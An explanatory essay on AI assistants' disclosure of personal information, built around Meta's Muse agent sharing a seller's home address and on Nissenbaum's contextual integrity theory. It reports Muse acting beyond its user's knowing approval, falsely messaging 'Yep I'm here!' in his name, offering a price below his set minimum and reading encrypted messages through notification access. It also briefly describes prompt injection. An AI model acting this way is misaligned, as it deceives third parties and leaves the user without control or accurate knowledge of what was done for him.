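# User control over what AI assistants reveal to others, and the theory of contextual integrity

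## What can an AI assistant reveal, and to whom?

An AI assistant is software that uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to act for a user. Many assistants can read the user's messages, calendar and files, send email and fill in forms on websites. This work involves giving other people and companies information about the user, such as a name for a restaurant booking or an address for a courier. Providers, the companies that run the assistants, give users some control over what the assistant shares, ranging from a single permission that covers everything it may later send to separate approval of each message. Privacy scholars disagree about why that difference should matter. In one influential account, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and what is appropriate depends more on the social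 setting than on anyone's permission.

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent, meaning an assistant that acts over many steps without a new request for each. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertised that it could fill out forms, negotiate for its user and sell a car for more money. Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a keyboard. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported for the Associated Press that Muse accepted a buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and gave out Robb's home address, all without his knowledge.

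Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gave the times of the buyer's visit from a summary that Muse later wrote for Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized in Robb's name and offered another day. Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first.

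David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, wrote publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar cases Meta had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and asking correctly for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him anything about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out at the time that the screenshots were not enough to tell whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

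Robb later told the Associated Press that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which already held his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. If he is right about the cause, his complaint and Singleton's general remark are compatible, because Muse had permission even though Robb had never knowingly agreed to send this buyer to his door.

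His assumption was fair. Meta promised in its launch post that Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate program called Sentinel allows each action that Muse proposes, blocks it or refers it to the user. Sensitive actions need approval, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead. A user has no obvious way to predict whether giving a home address to a buyer in a chat will need approval.

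Muse made a plainer mistake with another item, suggesting to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error without further comment. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he says he might use it again.

### How an assistant comes to hold personal information

The simplest source of information about a user is conversation. A user who wants help with a letter to a landlord will type in the address, the rent and the history of the dispute. Most assistants run on the provider's computers, and *Privacy considerations with AI tools*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that the provider may collect and store everything a person does with such a tool.

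Stored memory carries details from one conversation into later ones. According to Meta, users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can delete a remembered detail by typing a request such as "Forget that I'm a vegan". Muse can act on something its user mentioned only once. Meta gives the example of an agent that recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The friends are the data subjects, the people the information is about, and they may never have used Muse.

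Connected accounts give an assistant far more to reveal, because they include past records. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history in less than a second. The user can disconnect the account later but cannot take back what the agent has already read. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech said in the same story that an agent reading a user's texts is also reading what friends and family sent, whether or not they agreed to it.

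The last source is files and the device itself, which users seem least able to anticipate. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Reuters review of more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about Muse. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications by default on Android phones. With help from Signal's staff, Reuters reproduced the result on an Android phone, where the notification permission was enough for Muse to read the messages, and on a Mac, where Muse used Apple's screenshot and accessibility functions. The attempt failed on an iPhone. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but not from software that reads it once it is on the screen.

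### How the information leaves

Messages are the most familiar route by which an assistant reveals information, and Robb's address was disclosed in one. The assistant writes to a person as the user, and the recipient often cannot tell that software composed the text. Web forms are a second route. A form has fields for whatever its owner wants to know, whether or not the task requires it, so an agent that fills in every field it can will give a shop the user's birthday when buying a lamp. That would be over-disclosure, which means sharing information that the task, the recipient or the user's wishes did not warrant.

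Tool calls are harder for the user to see. A language model only produces text, so to act, it writes a short structured request that names a function in another program and supplies the details the function needs. The assistant's software runs the request and returns the result to the model. To put a dinner in a calendar, for instance, the model names the function that creates an event and supplies a title, a time and a list of guests, all of which go to the calendar's operator. A single connection can offer many functions. *Safety and approvals*, part of the French AI company Mistral's documentation, gives the example of a connector for the work-tracking service Linear that exposes dozens. Mistral sorts the functions into read-only tools and interactive ones that create, change or send data, and treats the interactive ones as riskier. This distinction is sensible for preventing damage to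 the user's records but less reliable for preventing disclosure, because a read-only search also sends data out. A query for cancer clinics near a home address changes no records but reveals a good deal about the user to the search service.

Models have differed in how readily they share sensitive data through third-party tools. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, an account of research there, reports that agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models did not refuse to handle Social Security numbers through such tools, while those running on GPT-4o consistently refused. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is better evidence that models vary than of how current models behave.

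When one person's agent bargains with another person's agent, each receives whatever the other sends and may store it for its own user. An agent can also be tricked by a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Using AI safely as a journalist* says agents are especially exposed because they often have access to private data, read material from strangers and can send messages out. The foundation does not expect a full solution soon, if ever, and advises journalists to keep agents off devices that hold highly sensitive information.

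Finally, the provider receives nearly everything, and may use it or pass it on without the user seeing. Axios reported that Meta can use people's queries to its models unless they opt out. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. It has also promised a version of Muse that encrypts the user's data with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta can access the data in the ordinary version. Courts and police can demand whatever a provider has stored.

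In some cases nobody outside the company can tell whether information has leaked, because a real detail and an invented one look the same on the screen. One post that Reuters reviewed described a chat about fishing weather to which Muse had added, unprompted, two bank balances, exact to the cent. Reuters could not determine whether such details were invented, and so disclosed nothing about anyone, or belonged to other users, which may be a serious breach. A member of Meta's AI staff told colleagues that built-in prompts push the agent to contact users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response. Meta called the incidents isolated and said it had fixed many of the inventions. By 24 November, the attorney general of Montana was leading an investigation by several states, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

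### Consent, control and engineering

Robb gave general consent, which is one broad permission, given in advance, that covers many later disclosures. A phone owner does the same by tapping "always allow" when a weather app first requests the phone's location, and may not think about it again for years.

Granular control lets a user allow, refuse or limit disclosures by type of information, recipient, purpose or occasion. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes how a user can let Claude, the company's assistant, read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation.

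Privacy engineering means designing a system to limit what can leak, regardless of what the user remembers to forbid. When Muse buys something through the payment service Link, Link generates a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the real one and the user doesn't have to decide anything.

Products mix the three. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists a range of settings for connected apps. Under the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes any change. A looser setting lets it read without asking, and another also lets it take low-risk actions. The loosest, "Allow all actions," removes the additional prompts, and OpenAI labels it as carrying elevated risk. Users can choose different settings for different accounts. These settings sort disclosures mainly by the kind of action and the account involved. Sharing sensitive information, such as health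 or financial details, may also trigger a further check, but ChatGPT rather than the user judges what is sensitive.

Muse has finer settings. Axios reported that its permissions can apply to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Even so, Robb wanted a buyer to get the address only once he himself had accepted the offer and agreed on a time, and most menus don't allow for a rule that specific. A user can state such a rule in words, as Robb did after the event, but then has to rely on the model to follow it. The $100 error is a reason for caution, because in that case Robb had set the limit beforehand. More prompts would also have a drawback. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve reflexively.

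### Three ideas of privacy

Most people would say something went wrong in Robb's case, but it is hard to say what. The oldest of the three main ideas of privacy equates it with secrecy. Information is private while it stays hidden, and a person who reveals it gives up that protection. American courts have sometimes reasoned this way. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers had no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dialled, because they had given them to the telephone company. On this view Robb lost very little, because his neighbours knew where he lived and he had entered the address on Marketplace himself.

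A second idea treats privacy as a matter of control. The American scholar Alan Westin gave the standard definition in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which describes privacy as the claim of people to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Many consent forms and privacy settings reflect this idea. Whether Robb had control in this sense depends on what counts as determining. He seemed to exercise it when he chose "always allow", but he also seemed to lack it, because he did not know that a stranger was on the way.

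The third idea is appropriate flow, and contextual integrity is its most developed version. People's expectations about how information should move differ between a doctor's surgery, a bank and a second-hand sale. Nissenbaum describes each flow by five parameters, including the recipient and the condition under which the information is passed on. Sellers routinely give buyers their addresses, so neither the address nor the recipient was unusual in Robb's case. But a seller normally gives out the address after deciding to sell and agreeing to be at home, and that condition was not met.

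That diagnosis fits the common reaction better than the other two, but it leaves the role of user control uncertain. Social norms can permit a disclosure the user dislikes or condemn one the user has approved. If norms already settle which flows are appropriate, it is unclear what users add by deciding about each one, or why many narrow decisions should be worth more than one broad permission. It is also uncertain whether the idea of appropriate flow can be applied to systems whose workings are opaque. Judging a flow by its setting requires knowing what passed, from whom and to whom. In the matter of the bank balances, neither the employees who saw the messages nor the reporters who investigated them could find that out.

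## How does contextual integrity judge whether a disclosure is appropriate?

Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to explain why people object to surveillance in public, where American privacy law offered little help. Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, summarises the law's guiding principles as protecting people from intrusive government agents, restricting access to sensitive information and keeping intruders out of private spaces. A company that films a street or logs ordinary purchases may break none of these principles. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that such a company can still violate privacy by gathering or spreading information in ways that do not suit the setting.

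Radics's article relied on two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern which information people may or must reveal in a given setting. For example, doctors expect patients to describe their symptoms, but patients do not expect to hear about their doctors' health. Norms of distribution govern how information may pass from one person to another. Radics listed free choice, confidentiality, need, entitlement and obligation among the possible grounds for passing it on. Robb's sale violated norms of distribution.

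The idea of separate settings with separate rules comes partly from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer argued that no single principle should govern the distribution of everything people value. Money may fairly buy a car but not a court verdict, and medical care should go to people according to need. Walzer called it tyranny when people use an advantage in one sphere to take what belongs to another sphere. Nissenbaum held that information also has different rules of distribution in different spheres, and she called surveillance that breaks those rules tyranny too.

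### The four theses

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, restated the theory as four theses, each building on the one before:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. Flows are appropriate when they conform to the informational norms of their context.
3. A complete norm specifies five parameters: data subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle.
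4. Whether a norm is ethically legitimate depends on the interests of the people it affects, on ethical and political values, and on the functions, purposes and values of the context.

Under the opening thesis, there is no presumption against sharing. An assistant that gives a courier the right address has not traded its user's privacy for convenience, because the flow was appropriate. Nissenbaum argues that people who talk about trading privacy for convenience or security usually mean secrecy, which, unlike privacy, is reduced every time information is shared. She also distinguishes privacy from data minimisation, the rule that a system may collect or share only the data needed for a stated purpose, so a system that shares less is not automatically more private in her sense.

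Contextual integrity judges a disclosure mainly by the norms that apply to it. Some norms appear in statutes, while others exist only as habits that people notice when somebody breaks them, as when a friend repeats the details of a troubled marriage. Norms can be strict or approximate, and they vary between cultures and over time. Nissenbaum contrasts them with "notice and choice", the approach behind most website privacy policies, in which a company respects privacy as long as it tells people what it will do and lets them refuse. Because that approach regulates only the procedure, a company could follow it and still send medical records to someone who should not see them.

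### What counts as a context

A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education, politics or commerce. Each has its own roles, activities and kinds of information. Healthcare has physicians and patients, examinations and treatments, symptoms and diagnoses. It also has purposes, such as curing disease and relieving pain, and values, such as fair access to care. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she had not emphasised purposes and values enough in her earlier work, and that they define the essence of a context. People who disagree about them, for instance over whether prevention matters more than cure, can still recognise healthcare as a distinct sphere.

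A context is distinct from a place, though some places are closely associated with one. Two nurses discussing a used car in a hospital corridor are not exchanging medical information, so the norms of healthcare barely apply to their conversation.

The meaning of "context" became a practical matter in 2012, when the Obama White House proposed that companies handle personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers provided it. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, found four meanings of the word in the debate around the proposal: a technical platform, an industry, a business model and a social domain. She defended the last. If the context were the business model, a company could define what respecting people required by deciding what it wanted to do with their data. The platform reading has a similar weakness in Robb's case, because it would let the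 way Facebook Marketplace works shape what a seller there could expect. Nissenbaum's reading starts instead from what people expect when they sell something second-hand.

A single task is usually too narrow to be a context. Booking a courier and answering a buyer are different tasks, but both belong to commerce, and the purposes of commerce explain why each may require an address. The boundaries are less clear when an assistant invites colleagues to a birthday dinner, which involves both work and friendship. In their online glossary, *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider tell evaluators to identify any relevant subcontexts. This helps with specialised settings, but it doesn't settle which norms should prevail when two contexts overlap.

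### Describing a flow

A flow can be written as a tuple, which is a list of values in a fixed order:

(sender, recipient, data subject, information type, transmission principle)

Nissenbaum gives the example of someone who applies for a mortgage and signs a waiver so that the bank can obtain a credit report. The tuple is:

(credit bureau, bank, applicant, credit report, with the applicant's signed waiver)

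Norms identify people and organisations by their roles, because a norm about banks and applicants should apply to any bank and any applicant. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, and Nissenbaum compares it to a sluicegate. Examples include consent, confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity, where each side learns the same kind of thing about the other. A condition can also contain further conditions. In the United States, a search warrant requires a judge's authorisation, which in turn requires probable cause.

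Leaving out one parameter can make a description cover both appropriate and inappropriate flows. A rule about who may learn how someone voted has to specify the data subject, because citizens in a democracy expect their own votes to be secret and their representatives' votes to be public. A change in the transmission principle is easier to miss. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras remove reciprocity, because people on a street can see who is looking at them but people on camera cannot. This is true even if, as defenders of the cameras argue, they capture only what any passer-by can already see. The recipient mattered in the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data about Facebook users. Many people were angry that it had bypassed users' consent, but they also objected to such a company having the data at all.

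For the same reason, the sentence "the assistant shared a home address" is too vague to judge. One reader may imagine a parcel delivery and another a stalker, so they could disagree about the case while holding the same norms. A check that looks only for sensitive information is also incomplete, because it covers only one of the five parameters. Nissenbaum allows shortcuts in restricted settings. Hospital software, for example, can usually assume that the data subject is a patient, provided its designers remember that they have made this assumption.

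Five parameters may not be enough. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth for how the recipient uses the information, since American health and financial privacy rules often mention use. She wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can get around rules that restrict the flow of data from another firm by buying that firm. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) instead proposes adding "transmission properties", which would cover technical protections such as the random noise that statisticians add to census results to hide individuals. For AI assistants, the omission of use seems more pressing, because a buyer who is properly given an address to collect a keyboard could then misuse it by adding it to a mailing list.

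### From description to judgement

In Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's account, the evaluator first identifies the context, then describes the flow by its five parameters, finds the norms that apply, and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it departs from a norm, it is a prima facie violation, which stands unless a further argument defeats it. If no norm covers the flow, they call this a lacuna, or gap. Both a departure and a gap require further evaluation.

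That evaluation has three layers. The first concerns interests: who benefits, who bears the burdens and risks, and who gains or loses power. The second concerns ethical and political values such as fairness, autonomy and democracy. A practice might do more good than harm overall and still be unjust to the people it harms.

Finally, the evaluator asks how the flow affects the purposes and values of its context. Nissenbaum illustrates this step, the most distinctive part of the theory, mainly with medical confidentiality. Employers might benefit from knowing which job applicants are ill, and an analysis of interests alone would weigh that benefit against the harm to patients. But patients who fear that employers will find out may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's and defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can count against a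 patient's wishes. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes pass information to public health officials over a patient's objection, to stop a disease from spreading.

Nissenbaum presumes in favour of entrenched norms, the ones already established in a context, because she takes them to reflect a settled compromise between people's interests and the purposes of the context. A new practice can overcome this presumption if it does better than the entrenched norms in a comparison across all three layers of the evaluation. Nissenbaum mentions social networks and online search among the welcome changes in how information flows, and says that older norms sometimes reflected only the limits of older technology. She also concedes that some norms may have survived because they suit powerful people, and she hopes the evaluation will expose those norms as well as defend the good ones.

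Nissenbaum's definition of privacy requires norms to be legitimate, but the glossary's analysis ends once a flow conforms to an existing norm, so an unjust practice could pass simply because it is well established. In the 2019 article, she says that evaluators can assess a practice's legitimacy directly, without comparing it with an older or newer one, but she gives no clear rule for when they should question a norm that a flow obeys.

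Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) write in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that analytical studies in human-computer interaction mostly use quantitative methods to identify appropriate information flows, and rarely use the full framework to evaluate them.

### The address, one change at a time

Suppose Robb wants someone to collect a keyboard from his home. In each flow below, the information type is Robb's home address, and Robb is both the data subject and the sender, acting through Muse. Each row differs from the previous one in only one parameter.

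| Recipient | Transmission principle | Comparison with the usual norm |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | On request, to arrange a collection | Conforms |
| Unverified buyer | On request, to arrange a collection | Departs from it |
| Unverified buyer | After Robb has accepted the offer and confirmed a pickup time | Conforms |

A courier needs an address to collect a parcel, and customers expect to provide one when they ask for a collection. That does not make every other use of the address appropriate. If the courier sold it to an advertiser, that would be a separate flow with a different sender, recipient and transmission principle. Nissenbaum raises the same issue about online shops, which need a customer's address for delivery but may then keep or share it.

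Replacing the courier with an unverified buyer changes the judgement. Sellers do not usually give their home address to everyone who asks about an advertisement, since many enquirers never buy anything and the seller knows nothing about them. Once the seller has accepted an offer and agreed a time, giving the address is normal again. The buyer is still unverified, but the seller has decided to let them come and expects them.

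Muse's disclosure of the address was a departure from the norm. It resembles the last row because Muse had already accepted the offer and agreed to a pickup, but Robb had not made those decisions and did not know about them. One could argue that they counted as his, since he had given Muse broad permissions and people do let others sell things for them. But a friend handling the sale would normally check that Robb was at home before sending a stranger there. Someone who thinks that no norm yet exists for software agents could call the flow a gap instead, and the evaluation would still have to continue.

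The disclosure went against the interests of Robb and anyone else living at the address, who risked an unexpected visitor, and of the buyer, who wasted a trip. But the new practice also has benefits. Sellers save time when an agent handles the whole exchange, buyers get quick answers, and Meta gains a more useful product. As for ethical values, the practice takes a decision about Robb's home away from him, and is hard to call fair when he bears most of the risk of an error in Meta's software.

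The purposes of commerce support the same conclusion. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides (Nissenbaum, 2025), includes buying, selling, profit, trust and honesty among the purposes and values of the marketplace. Buyers treat an address and a time as a sign that the seller will be there. If agents send these details without checking that the seller will be there, buyers can rely on them less, and honest sellers will find it harder to arrange a sale. Muse's speed is a benefit, but it does little for trade if the seller isn't there when the buyer arrives, so the entrenched norm should prevail here.

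A different design might overturn that judgement. An agent could release the address only after the buyer had paid a deposit and the calendar showed that the seller would be at home. This departs from the custom of the seller approving each buyer, but both sides might be safer than they are now. Changing the type of information could also help. An agent could give an early enquirer only the name of the neighbourhood, which is enough to judge how long the journey would be.

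### Informational norms as logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, expressed part of the theory in formal logic. The aim was to state privacy rules precisely enough for standard procedures to check whether a series of disclosures complies with them.

The model records what each person knows about every other person. Sending a message adds its contents to what the recipient knows. A trace is the history of these changes, together with the roles people held and the messages they sent. The norms determine which traces respect privacy.

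A positive norm says that information may pass if some condition holds. A negative norm says that it may pass only if some condition holds. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, give examples of both from HIPAA, the American law that protects health information. A hospital may disclose a patient's information for treatment, which is a positive norm. It may disclose psychotherapy notes only with the patient's authorisation, apart from some exceptions, which is a negative norm. A disclosure has to satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it. The general rule, slightly simplified, is:

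send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t) → (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …)

Here p₁ is the sender, p₂ the recipient, m the message, q the data subject and t the information type. Each P is a positive norm, or permission, and each N is a negative norm, or restriction. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula says that if one person sends another a message containing information about someone, the message must be covered by at least one permission and must not break any restriction.

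The logic therefore forbids any flow that no positive norm permits. The informal theory is more lenient, since it leaves such a flow for someone to evaluate. An assistant that followed the formal rule would refuse any disclosure its designers had not foreseen, which is cautious but would often annoy its user.

Many privacy rules also depend on the order of events. American financial law, for instance, lets a bank share certain customer information with an unrelated company only if the customer has had a chance to opt out and has not done so. Other rules create later duties. If a patient arrives in a coma, a hospital may include them in its directory without asking first, but must give them the chance to object when that becomes practicable. Ordinary logic has no convenient way to express such rules, so Barth and colleagues used temporal logic, which has symbols for relations such as "at some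 time in the past", "since" and "eventually".

In the same style, a negative norm for Robb's sale could read:

inrole(p₁, seller) ∧ inrole(p₂, buyer) ∧ (q = p₁) ∧ (t = home address) → (¬cancel(p₁, p₂) S confirm(p₁, p₂))

The symbol ¬ means "not" and S means "since". The formula means that a seller may send a buyer the seller's own home address only if the seller has already confirmed a pickup with that buyer and has not cancelled it since. It does not specify whether a confirmation that Muse writes in Robb's name counts as Robb's, and someone has to decide that before a computer can apply the rule.

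Some conditions are difficult to automate even when their meaning is agreed. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime, but nobody can tell from a message log what the hospital suspected. Datta and colleagues wrote an auditing program that checks as much of a policy as the available records allow and leaves the rest to be checked against later records or by human auditors. They tested it on simulated logs against the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule. Such auditing can detect a breach and help establish who was responsible, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

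### Whether people judge flows this way

If the theory describes people's expectations correctly, their judgements should depend on several parameters at once. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, a scholar of business ethics, tested this in a series of surveys that asked respondents to rate vignettes, or short descriptions of situations. A computer randomly varied several details of each vignette, so the researchers could estimate how much each detail affected the ratings without asking people to explain what mattered to them.

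In the earlier surveys, which covered many types of information, respondents were often willing to share supposedly private information in the right circumstances, and they cared about who obtained information from public records and how. Nissenbaum reports that all five parameters affected their judgments, and that people could interpret an incomplete description in different ways. Westin's well-known measure of general concern about privacy did not significantly predict how they judged particular cases.

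Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, studied the tracking of people in public places. About 1,500 members of a nationally representative American panel each took one of three surveys and rated 30 vignettes on a slider from "Definitely Not OK" (−100) to "Definitely OK" (+100). One vignette described an employer that used geo-tagged social media posts to find out whether a person was at home.

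The simplest survey varied who received the data, how they obtained it and which place it revealed, and its average rating was −28.66. Another survey added how long the tracking lasted, from a few minutes to a year, and its average was −35.96. The most detailed survey also included what the recipient inferred, for example that someone who visited a liquor store might have a drinking problem, and its average was −46.16.

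A year of tracking and a guess about someone's drinking make the practice itself more intrusive, so people's tendency to judge incomplete descriptions too kindly may be only part of the explanation. The effects of individual details are more informative. Respondents objected most to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. They reacted more strongly when tracking revealed a meaningful place, such as home or work, than when it produced only coordinates. The length of the tracking stopped mattering once the vignette stated what was inferred, which suggests that people had disliked long tracking mainly because of what it could reveal.

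A pilot study of 1,200 people recruited online produced some less expected results. Vignettes about "you" averaged −35.32, compared with −27.05 for similar vignettes about "a person". Respondents did not distinguish between "GPS" and "location". Replacing GPS with a street address raised the rating by only 5.69 points on a 200-point scale, and replacing it with a city raised it by 8.19. These small differences suggest that less precise information may not always reassure people, although a seller who chooses to name a neighbourhood is in a different position from someone a company is tracking.

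The location surveys support the claim that people consider several factors together, but they do not fully test the five parameters. Martin and Nissenbaum varied only some of the parameters, for practical reasons, and used the method of collection as a proxy for the transmission principle. The main surveys did not vary whether the person had consented. They asked whether each practice was "OK" to learn what respondents thought the norms were, rather than what they personally preferred, but Martin and Nissenbaum acknowledged that respondents might not separate the two. They also set aside the question of whether the norms were legitimate, so the ratings are evidence of existing expectations but do not show which ones deserve protection.

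## Why is one general consent not enough?

Martin and Nissenbaum's main surveys left consent out, but companies often rely on it to justify collecting and sharing personal data. Online, they usually use notice and choice, also called notice and consent. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, gives two reasons for this approach's appeal. It resembles control, because each person can weigh the offer and decide. It also suits a free market, where personal data is part of what buyers exchange for a service, and buyers who know the terms can judge whether the exchange is worthwhile.

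General consent to an AI assistant extends this procedure to messages that nobody has written yet. Some objections to it apply mainly to broad permissions and would be much weaker if the assistant asked about each disclosure. Others would still apply however often the assistant asked, so they give no reason to prefer many small permissions to one large one.

### What people can read and foresee

Few people read privacy policies, and reading them all would take too long. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited, even if they read each policy only once that year. Companies also reserve the right to change their policies, so a careful reader would have to keep checking them.

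Reformers have proposed shorter notices, perhaps laid out like nutrition labels. Nissenbaum considers this futile because of what she calls the transparency paradox. People will not read or understand a notice that describes every flow, condition and exception, but a notice short enough to read leaves out details that could change their decision, such as which business partners receive the data and what those partners have promised to do with it. She allows for rare exceptions, such as a service that shares nothing and destroys all personal data after each session.

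Her main example was online advertising, where only a handful of experts could have fully described the flows of information. A list from April 2011 named 2,766 advertising servers, and new companies and contracts kept appearing, so even an accurate notice would soon have been outdated.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and settings of five chatbots in February 2026 and found that some choices had additional effects. One provider kept conversations for five years instead of 30 days if the user let it train models on them. With at least two others, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrode the user's refusal of training for that whole conversation. A label such as "help improve our models" would be accurate in all these cases but omit what many users would want to know. Christakis also cites research in which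 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots.

The transparency paradox is worst when one notice has to cover many flows. Suppose Muse had asked Robb whether it could send his home address to a particular buyer who wanted to collect the keyboard at nine that evening. Robb could have read that request in a few seconds, and it would have left out little about the message itself. The paradox is therefore a good reason to prefer specific permissions, but even the best prompt describes only the next step. Robb could not have known what the buyer would later do with the address. If the recipient were a company with hundreds of partners, a full account of where the address might go would be as unreadable as a detailed general notice.

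### Harmless facts and other people's facts

Even a user who understood each disclosure could misjudge the combined effect. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that people should assess the costs and benefits of sharing data cumulatively, which a series of individual choices does not let them do. Suppose an assistant gives a buyer its user's address on Monday so the buyer can collect a lamp. On Wednesday the same buyer asks about a chair, and the assistant replies that the user is away until the 14th. Each message is ordinary, but together they give the buyer the address of a house that is empty until the 14th.

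Facts that don't normally identify anyone alone can also identify people when combined. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%.

Solove's point is an argument against general consent, because users who tap "allow" can't add up disclosures that haven't happened yet. Granular control has almost as much trouble with this. A user who had approved both messages to the buyer might easily have missed the connection between them, especially after two days and a dozen other prompts. It would help more to keep a record of what each recipient already knows, which Barth and colleagues' logical model does and an ordinary permission screen doesn't.

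Other people's disclosures can also defeat a person's refusal to share information. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the tyranny of the minority in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). When a few people volunteer a fact about themselves, a company can learn which patterns accompany it and infer the same fact about people who never disclosed it. The American retailer Target, for example, studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby-gift registry and used the patterns to estimate which other customers were pregnant.

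Users can also more directly expose people they know. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) states that if a user connects a phone's address book, OpenAI uploads information from it and checks which contacts use its services. OpenAI also tells the user if any of the other contacts join later. The user agreed to this, but the contacts may not know it happened.

These are serious problems for consent of any kind, so asking the user more often would not solve them. A shopper who refused a hundred narrow requests from Target would be as exposed to the pregnancy estimate as one who refused a single broad request. She would need a rule that limited the inference or its use, whatever other customers had agreed to. A prompt about each contact would let the phone's owner leave some people out, but the owner would still be deciding for them.

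### Three thousand flows and one switch

Website operators usually know roughly what they want to collect when they ask for consent, but what an agent will share is often unknown at that point. When Robb gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, nobody could have known who would receive his address or when Muse would send it. Of the five parameters, his "always allow" permission settled little beyond the sender. A buyer might also have asked about something neither Robb nor Meta had anticipated, such as whether he lived alone.

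An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that an assistant can read 40 types of information about its user, from shoe size to medical diagnoses, and deals with 25 kinds of recipient, including couriers, employers and marketplace buyers. Suppose too that it can share information on three conditions: the recipient may use it once, keep it in confidence, or pass it on freely. If the sender and the data subject stay the same, the number of possible flows is:

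40 × 25 × 3 = 3,000

Many assistants also hold information about other people. Adding a partner, a child and a friend as possible data subjects would raise the total to 12,000.

A single switch allows or blocks all 3,000 flows together. If the user would object to 600 of them, turning the switch on permits 600 unwanted flows, and turning it off blocks 2,400 acceptable ones. Even one exception can help. If six of the information types concern health and ten of the recipients are shops, a rule against giving health information to shops blocks 6 × 10 × 3 = 180 flows.

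The count overstates the practical danger, because most of these flows will never come up and a competent assistant will not send a diagnosis to a courier just because a switch allows it. It better measures how much the user has left to the assistant's judgement. It also does not justify asking the user 3,000 questions. In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove objects to express consent partly because requests from thousands of organisations would overwhelm people.

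### In defence of general consent

Someone who chooses "always allow" may understand the risk and accept it. Agents are attractive mainly because they can finish a task while the user does something else, and a user who has to approve every message loses much of that benefit. A person may reasonably decide that the time saved is worth an occasional awkward disclosure. Preventing that choice would be paternalistic, which is why Solove describes consent as a dilemma. He thinks consent to the use of personal data is often not meaningful, but that paternalistic measures deny people's freedom to choose even more directly.

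Human assistants are the best precedent for general consent. Executives give them access to email, calendars and credit cards without listing what they may tell each caller, and few people would call that arrangement invalid. American law supports this kind of delegation. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of agency law, agents may take steps necessary or incidental to the objectives of the person they act for, as the agents reasonably understand those objectives.

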